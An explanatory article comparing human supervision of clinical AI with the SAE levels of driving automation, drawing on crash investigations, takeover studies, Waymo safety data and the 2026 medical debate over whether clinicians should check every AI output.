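# Human supervision of clinical AI: the comparison with self-driving cars and what partial automation requires in healthcare

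## Clinical AI, clinician oversight and the levels of driving automation

Clinical AI is software that does part of a health professional's work, such as reading scans, estimating risks, writing notes, suggesting diagnoses or ordering tests. Hospitals mostly deploy it on the condition that a clinician checks its output and is responsible for the result. Similarly, some cars steer themselves while a driver watches. Engineers use a numbered scale to describe how much of the driving a car does and what the person still has to do. Since 2017, several writers on medicine have borrowed that scale.

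### The kinds of clinical AI, and the clinician's part in each

Image readers take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and return a finding. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) gives the example of a tool that classifies a picture of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The health professional looks at both the picture and the classification, then decides. Other image readers change the order in which scans are reviewed. For example, software that detects strokes on brain scans can alert a physician, who sees the scan sooner but still makes the diagnosis.

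Risk scores use the patient's record (blood results, vital signs, past diagnoses) to produce a number, such as the chance that a ward patient will develop sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The clinician has no image to check the number against, so checking it means reading the chart or going to the bedside. Some systems also recommend treatment. In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) describe their own system, the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. Medicine has no agreed gold standard for those doses, so a supervising doctor often cannot judge a recommendation simply right or wrong.

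Language models now draft visit notes and replies to patients' messages. The clinician edits and signs the draft. To catch an invented or missing sentence, the clinician has to remember the visit or reread the record. Diagnostic chat systems answer typed questions about a case, and the clinician weighs the answer against the guidelines and the patient. One such system, Prof. Valmed, searches a curated database of guidelines and published literature. In 2025 it became the first language model with formal European approval as a medical device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language people use about AI.

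Agents carry out a series of steps by themselves. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a paper in Nature, reports on an agent that took histories, ordered tests, diagnosed conditions and proposed treatments in a sandboxed health record, a test environment closed off from live care. The agent outperformed experienced clinicians. The supervising clinician's role depends on whether such an agent's orders wait for approval. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* draws a similar regulatory line between an agent that drafts text for a person to sign, which is a documentation aid, and one that writes data into the record or proposes executable orders, which starts to look like a medical device.

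The clinician's check is very important because many products have little evidence behind them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved up to August 2024. There was no clinical performance study for 24% of the devices, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

### Terms for supervision and its failures

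With a human in the loop, a person must approve or change each AI output before it takes effect, as when a draft note waits for a signature. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and steps in when needed, as an anaesthetist does with a pump that adjusts its own dose. Case-by-case review means a clinician checks every output, rather than a sample or overall statistics. Clinical AI is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

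In partial automation, a machine does all or most of a task while a person stays responsible for noticing and correcting its failures. The fallback is the person or procedure that takes over when the system fails or meets conditions it wasn't designed for.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it can cause an error in a single decision. Vigilance decrement develops over a shift, as people become worse at noticing rare events the longer they monitor for them. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through long reliance on a tool. It develops over months or years and matters most when the tool is wrong or unavailable.

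Researchers who measure supervision need separate figures for the AI errors a reviewer misses and the errors a reviewer introduces. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. A false override occurs when the reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. One remedy under study, cognitive forcing, makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

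### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued the scale in 2014 as J3016. The current edition is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what appears there. The levels differ in who does each part and who takes over when something fails.

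| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Ordinary car, even with automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Person; the system handles either steering or speed | Person | Person | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed; the person does the rest | Person | Person | General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot |
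| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
| 4, high driving automation | System, under stated conditions | System | System | Driverless taxi in a mapped part of a city |
| 5, full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System | None in use by late 2025 |

The table describes the roles that designers intend. J3016 specifies that a driver who ignores the road at level 1 or 2 still has the role of driver, so a car's level does not show how well anyone is supervising it. Similarly, a clinician's signature on an output does not show how carefully the clinician read it.

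In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, described "a very bright line" between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 and below, the system recognises only some of what can happen on a road, and it may give no warning when it meets something else. Wendling explained that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the car keeps a camera on the driver's face and switches the feature off if attention lapses. The driver has to detect the system's failures at any moment, with or without a warning.

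At level 3 the system, rather than the person, must recognise that it has failed or is about to reach its limits, and then ask the person to take over. The previous edition, SAE International's *J3016 201806* (2018), requires this request to come early enough for a typical person to respond appropriately. The person need not supervise, but must stay qualified, available and receptive to the request. At level 4 the person no longer has to be ready to take over. Wendling gave the example of a car that fails on a bridge with no hard shoulder, where a level 3 system may be unable to reach safety alone but a level 4 system must always do so.

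The step from 2 to 3 matters most because it settles who has to notice that something is wrong. Manufacturers have advertised "level 2-plus" products, and Wendling rejected the label: "There are no in-betweens!" A car that drives itself completely except for occasional errors, which the driver must catch, is a level 2 car however rare the errors become. Partial automation therefore asks for constant attention from someone to whom the machine has left very little to do. (How well drivers meet that demand is a matter for the road data.)

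A level of automation means little without the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a car, these cover road types, weather, light, geography and features such as lane markings, and the system performs as designed only when all of them are met. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple. A level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer, despite its lower level.

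In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found a gap between what the standard defines and what these groups understand or need. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent version, which it lists as due for revision.

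### How the levels came into medicine

The idea appeared early in radiology, where *Self-driving doctors?* (Rubens, 2017) sketched a medical counterpart to J3016 without numbering its levels. Rubens, then a technology chief at the equipment maker Philips Healthcare, proposed that types of exam and patient conditions replace road conditions, and that the user's review and approval replace driver supervision. Rubens added two criteria, whether the AI can explain its reasoning and how much its output affects the patient, since sorting patients by risk differs from prescribing a treatment. Rubens also wondered whether a run of good experiences would make clinicians trust the software too much.

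Robotics researchers published a six-level scale for medical robots in the same year. Most surgical robots with FDA clearance are still at level 1 of such a scale, according to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, a 2026 review. The surgeon chooses, performs and monitors every movement, and the machine filters out tremor or blocks movement into forbidden zones.

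The model that Danielle Bitterman and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2020 follows the logic of the driving scale most closely. Its levels differ in who monitors and responds to events, who serves as backup, and how narrow a medical domain and population the system is for. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) lists the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Harvard Medical School's *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from the laboratory that developed the model, presents it as a way to grade risk for regulators and evaluators. Bitterman and colleagues doubted that full automation was achievable soon, because every new domain and population needs its own clinical evaluation.

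Festor and colleagues use five levels, from 0 to 4, and ask who makes the final decision and who is responsible for it. In their example, an AI doses a drug. At level 1 it recommends a dose, and at level 2 it changes the dose while doctors continually check. At level 3 nobody watches continuously, and the AI calls for help when it is uncertain. The final decision passes from human to AI between levels 2 and 3, the same point at which monitoring passes from driver to car in driving automation.

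*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022), by Richa Pant of the imaging company DeepTek and colleagues, returns to six levels and sorts them by how much the radiologist must still do. At level 2, the software can put urgent scans first, but a radiologist must approve every diagnosis. At level 3, it diagnoses unsupervised under predefined conditions, with a radiologist available when those conditions fail. As an example of such a failure, the paper cites a model for detecting COVID-19 on scans that was developed on data from Hong Kong hospitals and performed worse on German data. Yet it closes by predicting that radiologists will keep the final decision and supervise the software, which is level 2 on its own scale.

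The newest version is *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026). It assigns levels using five factors: what the system can do by itself, how much decision authority it holds, how much human oversight it needs, its clinical operating domain, and the risk. If these factors point to different levels, the authority to carry out actions determines the level. The clinical operating domain includes factors with no equivalent in driving, such as contraindications and the period in which a dentist can still reverse a step. Level 3 is again the turning point because the system begins to act on the patient, for instance when a robot guides an implant along a path the dentist has approved. The framework grades functions rather than whole products, so the planning software in the same procedure may be at level 2. It has not been empirically validated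 or gone through a formal consensus process.

The same level number means different things on different scales. A driver at SAE level 3 may look away from the road, but a dentist at Shujaat's level 3 has to keep watching the robot and be ready to stop it, which corresponds to SAE level 2. At level 4 in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*, the software requests a radiologist in complex cases, and a car that relied on a person in that way would be at SAE level 3. A vendor's claim to have a "level 3" product therefore means very little until the vendor names the scale and says who has to notice the errors.

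### A screening mammogram at each level

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. The reader either reports it as normal or recalls the woman for further tests, and most results are normal. SAE International assigns automation levels to car features by asking a few yes-or-no questions, including whether the feature needs supervision in normal operation, whether it relies on a person when it fails, and whether its scope is limited. These questions can also be applied to AI that reads mammograms.

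At level 0, the radiologist reads the images and the software only stores and displays them. J3016 leaves systems that only warn outside its scale, because a warning does not change who drives. By that rule, software that marks a suspicious spot for a radiologist who still reads every image adds no automation, although Shujaat would put a similar dental tool at level 1. Under J3016's logic, level 1 begins when the software takes over one part of the job, such as measuring breast density, and the radiologist does the rest.

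At level 2, the software reads the whole exam and proposes "normal" or "recall", and the radiologist looks at every exam and signs off. If the software misses a cancer, the screen shows no warning. The radiologist has to find the cancer despite a proposal of "normal", after a long run of exams in which that proposal was correct. This is a clear example of partial automation, and it makes both automation bias and vigilance decrement more likely.

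At level 3, the software issues some results alone and hands the other exams to a radiologist. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a scheme of this sort by Leibig and colleagues. The software reports the exams it rates as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to radiologists, who do not see its predictions. If they miss a lesion that the software is confident about, the software warns them. The 2025 paper argues that confidence scores are too narrow a basis for deciding who reads what, and that clinical context, such as a strong family history, should also count. No radiologist sees a cancer that the software confidently rates as normal, so safety also depends on how reliable its confidence scores are. Shujaat warns that poorly calibrated systems can be overconfident on unfamiliar cases.

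A level 4 system would handle every exam in its operating domain, including those it could not interpret. For those it would need a safe default, the equivalent of a self-driving car pulling over to the side of the road. The obvious default is to recall the woman, but a recall causes worry and takes up an appointment, and too many recalls would overwhelm the clinic. Radiologists would still read exams outside the domain, perhaps those of women with breast implants or from a scanner the developers never tested. A level 5 system would read any mammogram from any machine, with no radiologist as backup.

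## What partly automated and driverless cars have shown

Most of the road evidence comes from level 2 and level 4 cars. Ordinary buyers own millions of level 2 cars, which a driver has to supervise. The best-documented level 4 cars are the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs in several American cities. Level 3 cars are still very rare, so researchers have studied their handovers to the driver mostly in simulators.

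### Attention in cars that need a watching driver

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to catch such errors, but federal investigators concluded that the operator had been looking at a phone.

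The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a much closer record of a driver's attention in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report examines two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford on BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system, ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the car nor the driver braked. Three people in the other vehicles died.

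In the San Antonio crash, a camera tracked the driver's eyes. During the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Each look at the screen was within the two seconds that US guidelines for in-car devices allow. But the driver watched the road for only one of the five seconds, in glances too short to recognise a stopped car. Moments earlier, a driver in an ordinary car without cruise control had changed lanes to avoid the same obstacle.

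The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret because the driver was impaired, was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and was probably using a phone. The NTSB lists overreliance on the automation as one of several likely factors.

Crash investigations start from failures, so they can't show how often supervision fails. Studies of ordinary driving give some indication. The NTSB cites several in which drivers using level 2 systems used phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when driving manually. Newer systems that steer for longer without interruption led to considerably more of this than earlier systems from the same carmaker. Owners of three makes of car told researchers they thought it was safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually. Drivers seem to pay less attention when the system is smoother, which offsets some of the benefit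 of the improvement.

Crash totals don't give a crash rate either. Tesla reported 2,439 incidents at level 2 between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the national total. But Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, so the national database probably misses many crashes involving other makes.

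### How long drivers take to regain control

At level 3, the driver must take over when the car requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Across 520 cases in the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres.

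That average is a poor guide for design because means from different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers took far longer than the rest. Demanding side tasks slowed drivers down, and urgency sped them up. Results from real cars could also differ substantially from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues found that more warning improves the outcome only up to a point. Drivers overreact when they have too little time, but may treat the request as a false alarm when they have far too much. The review therefore recommends a warning time that adapts to the driver and the situation, though this still needs testing.

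A driver who has started to brake may still not be in control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations at the edge of what their steering could handle. On average, one car issued takeover requests 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. That is about a fifth of the average takeover time, so a driver who waited for the request would have reacted too late.

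At level 2, drivers often step in without being prompted. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers on real roads, each running from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after. They excluded cases where the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the assistance switched off.

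In 2,031 of the clips, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of these clips, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

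The safety margin is often thinnest after the driver has taken over, because people step in when a gap is already shrinking and braking takes time to work. A successful takeover can therefore still be a close call, and this doesn't show that the driver responded badly. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many drivers were correcting a system that braked later than they would have. The drivers may not be typical, since many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and they may pay more attention than an ordinary owner.

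### What driver monitoring changes

Some level 2 cars have checked only for force on the steering wheel, which can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the driver's face is better, but both Fords had one and it failed to keep either driver's attention on the road.

In San Antonio, any look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds, restarted the car's five-second countdown to an alert. The monitor rated the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a person in an identical car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded this as a look at the windscreen.

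The European crash-rating programme Euro NCAP sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also when short looks away add up to ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well past the ten-second limit.

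An extra warning might not have been enough. The same driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, looked up, and went back to the screen. If a driver keeps doing this, the car's next response matters more, and that response varies widely between cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reported its tests in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). When a test driver looked away with both hands full, a Lexus began audible and visual alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems gave fewer than two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds.

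Another approach is to leave the driver something to do. Some systems stay on when the driver nudges the wheel, and others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 regular users. Those whose cars shared the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey measured stated intentions rather than observed behaviour, and people who choose different makes of car may differ in other ways.

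Monitoring drivers can bring their eyes back to the road, at least for a moment. It is still unclear whether monitoring reduces crashes, and the US road safety regulator is still studying how well it works against distraction.

### Partial automation compared with automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles in partial automation. The person drives, and the system brakes only when a collision is close. Most cars with partial automation also have emergency braking, so anyone who simply compared them with older cars would attribute the effect of emergency braking to partial automation.

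HLDI (2019), a bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, reported signs that Nissan's level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but later work did not confirm this. According to IIHS (2024), insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking than for Rogues without them, and adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

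Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so thousands of scrapes in car parks could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer.

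*Convenience or safety system* compares ProPILOT Assist with emergency braking alone on different types of road. Rear-end crash rates with ProPILOT Assist were 26% lower on motorways and similar roads, where drivers use the system most, but 43% lower on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch it on. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane.

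Nobody has shown convincingly that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevents, and these data don't show that it causes more. IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further than the data when he called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The researchers could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems might do better.

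Emergency braking did not act in either Ford crash, probably because it could not handle a stationary vehicle at night when the car was approaching at motorway speed. From September 2029, a US rule will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid stopped vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash counts and mileage, and by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its researchers had earlier published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and Waymo summarises the results by type of crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has compared insurance claims. The main comparison from outside the company is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), although it too depends on mileage Waymo volunteers.

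| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | All drivers on similar streets in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with any injury; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | Human drivers, by type of crash | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians; 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
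| Swiss Re | 25 million | Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer property damage claims; 90% fewer bodily injury claims |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | All drivers in the same places | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |

The human crash rate is the harder one to measure, because Waymo must report even minor crashes while people leave about half of theirs unreported. Waymo's analysts start from police-reported crashes in the same counties and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, they also raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that are never reported to police. That gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

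IIHS instead removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Of 736 public-road crashes by driverless and test cars from all companies, it kept 22%. Only 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo itself reports an injury-crash rate in San Francisco 90% lower than human drivers'. The two analyses count different outcomes over different periods, but the gap shows how much a city-level result depends on method.

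Both show a reduction, and it is large. There were also 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that matters because Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with no occupant to injure. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 48% fewer causing injuries.

The benchmark is the average human driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An alert, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars partly addresses this, since those cars tend to have better safety features. The figures also leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and the cities it serves get no appreciable snow. The cars keep to roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The totals also combine years of software versions, so the next version may perform differently.

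In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* that we don't know whether they are. IIHS's results, published six months later, make that answer hard to defend for ordinary crashes on city streets where Waymo operates, but it still holds for deaths.

### Staged release and remote staff

Waymo introduced its driverless cars city by city. The project began in 2009, and the public driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. The company has also tested cars with a person supervising, and 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS kept in its analysis happened in that mode. Before each software release, Waymo assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk under the stated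 conditions.

The operating domain can shrink again. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026), an essay by a neurosurgeon who favours driverless cars, lists several setbacks. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. In June, after several cars entered motorway sections closed for construction, Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet and suspended motorway driving. Because all the cars run the same software, a fault can affect the whole fleet, and a single update can correct it.

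Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later wound the company down.

A Waymo car sends a request to remote staff when it meets something unusual. They can answer it or suggest another route, but they don't drive the car. Meanwhile the car has to keep itself safe, by stopping if necessary. The staff do not watch each car for errors, as a level 2 driver must.

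A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 tested this arrangement. Traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. Because the power cut affected many cars at once, requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights on, several at the same intersections, and other drivers had to go round them. According to Slotkin, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash or an injury. The delays blocked roads rather than causing collisions because the cars did not need an answer to stay safe.

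### The claim that cars with safety features kill 70% more people

One claim in the 2026 debate about medical AI is that cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would. Measuring this requires a death rate for Waymo's cars, but the company says they have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths.

The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* gives 36,640 road deaths in a recent year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. Slotkin counts two deaths in crashes that involved driverless Waymos, and says the Waymo was not at fault in either. These numbers are too small to establish or rule out a 70% difference.

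The closest published match is Swiss Re's comparison of Waymo with recent human-driven cars, but it counted insurance claims rather than deaths. It also found a far larger gap. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, which means the human-driven cars had about ten times as many. IIHS's figure of 68% looks similar to the claimed 70%, but it covers crashes of all severities and human-driven cars of every age, with or without safety features. It also means that people have about three times as many crashes as Waymo, not 70% more. The 70% figure could be a projection from crash or injury rates, but it is not a measured difference in deaths.

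## What medicine is said to learn from cars, and where the comparison fails

The 70% figure comes from a dispute over whether doctors should check clinical AI at all. Some physicians want a clinician in charge of every decision. Others would withdraw supervision in stages, as Waymo did, or remove the clinician from any task that AI does better alone. Still others think clinicians make poor safety inspectors and want software companies and hospitals to be responsible instead. These positions overlap, and Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has contributed to several.

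### A clinician in charge of every decision

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists five responsibilities that the AMA expects to outlast any change in technology: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026) in an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, also wants AI to complement doctors' decisions, not replace them, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

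The best argument for this view is about treatment rather than diagnosis. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News describes it in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and there may be no correct answer. Many patients have several diseases at once, or want something other than what the trials measured. Doctors are often right to depart from the guideline, and someone has to be accountable when they do. Parsons and Rodman think that a doctor who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that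 faces no consequences.

In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), a podcast for physicians, Wachter describes a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug that costs $50,000, slows the disease by three months and carries a 1% chance of a brain bleed. Whether software recommends the drug depends on somebody's view of what three months are worth, and that view might be a hospital's or an insurer's rather than the doctor's. Driving involves few such judgments, because the passenger chooses the destination and nearly everyone wants the same thing on the way there. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (Lazarus, 2026), a psychiatrist makes a similar objection to comparisons with automatic landing, since the runway is fixed but people may disagree about the goals of medical care.

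Parsons and Rodman say, though, that a clinician owns a decision only while the clinician "still reasons about the decision", and this condition creates a difficulty for their own side. A doctor who signs drafts without thinking about them takes the blame without meeting it. Their argument therefore supports keeping doctors in decisions that depend on a patient's goals. It gives much less support to a rule that a doctor must approve every output, since some outputs, such as whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic eye disease, don't depend on what the patient wants.

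The AMA's framework is also milder than Whyte's remark. It calls for physicians to help decide which tasks technology can safely support and "where human oversight remains essential", which suggests that oversight is not essential everywhere. Professional standing also matters in this debate. In October 2026 the AMA and five specialty societies complained that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise, as Littrell (2026) reported in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. Wachter admits that doctors are "rooting for the humans because we are them", and he thinks they should test that bias.

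### Less supervision, one stage at a time

Wachter takes a driverless Waymo about once a week and sometimes naps in the back. In his book *A Giant Leap* (2026) and in the podcast, he argues that medicine should copy the way Waymo earned that trust. Cruise control and automatic braking came first, then millions of miles with a person at the wheel in case something went wrong. In his view, medicine should likewise start with visit notes and chart summaries, where a mistake seldom does lasting harm, and move on to diagnosis and treatment later.

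His main fear is a single, widely reported death. He expects AI to eventually make a mistake that kills a patient, and he thinks the backlash could set the field back five years if hospitals haven't built up trust by then. He cites Cruise as a warning, because an accident that badly injured one pedestrian helped to end the company.

The argument for eventually dropping supervision rests on access to care. Wachter told Health Populi, a health care blog, about an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver the recommended preventive care. A patient may wait a month for an appointment when an AI could answer immediately. If software can safely diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary infection and prescribe for it, requiring a doctor's approval leaves some people untreated. Wachter compares this with the arrival of nurse practitioners, who worried doctors 30 years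 ago and now see patients routinely. The case for tolerating an imperfect machine may be stronger in medicine than on the road, where people choosing a driverless taxi could usually have a human driver instead.

Some hospital leaders expect the later stages soon. Informatics leaders at NYU Langone Health in New York think that within about five years AI will adjust blood-pressure drugs and screen for diabetic eye disease with nobody checking, according to MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026). Norden and Shah are more cautious in *What AI in Health Care Can Learn from the Long Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (*NEJM Catalyst*). They recommend going step by step, as Waymo did, beginning with AI that supports physicians. But they think that while full replacement might suit vehicles, health care should prefer augmentation.

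One weakness in the comparison is that the job changes between Wachter's stages. Waymo's cars did the same job, driving, at each stage, with less help or in more places, so a good record at one stage was evidence about the next. Even a million accurate visit notes are not evidence that a program can choose a dose of insulin. But they may make doctors more comfortable with AI in general, which could lead them to trust a new tool before there is evidence that it works.

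The supervised stage also has to produce evidence. Waymo's test drivers had only to supervise the car, and the company could study each time they took the wheel. Even a dedicated supervisor can fail, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Clinicians supervise the AI while they treat patients. Unless the hospital records every change they make to the AI's output and later finds out whether the change was right, it will know little more about the AI after a year of supervised use than it did at the start.

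### AI without the clinician

The most direct challenge to the AMA is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in August 2026 in JAMA, the AMA's own journal. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Both Khoslas have business interests in the answer. Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies.

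They begin by saying that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.

They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects the AI will make the results worse on average. They cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and Medical Economics describes the two causes they propose. The first is false overrides, since people, and especially experts, tend to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. The second is deskilling, since doctors who seldom do a task become worse at judging it. A similar change happened in chess, where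 a computer beat the world champion in 1997. For a time, a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone, but by 2017 that advantage had gone.

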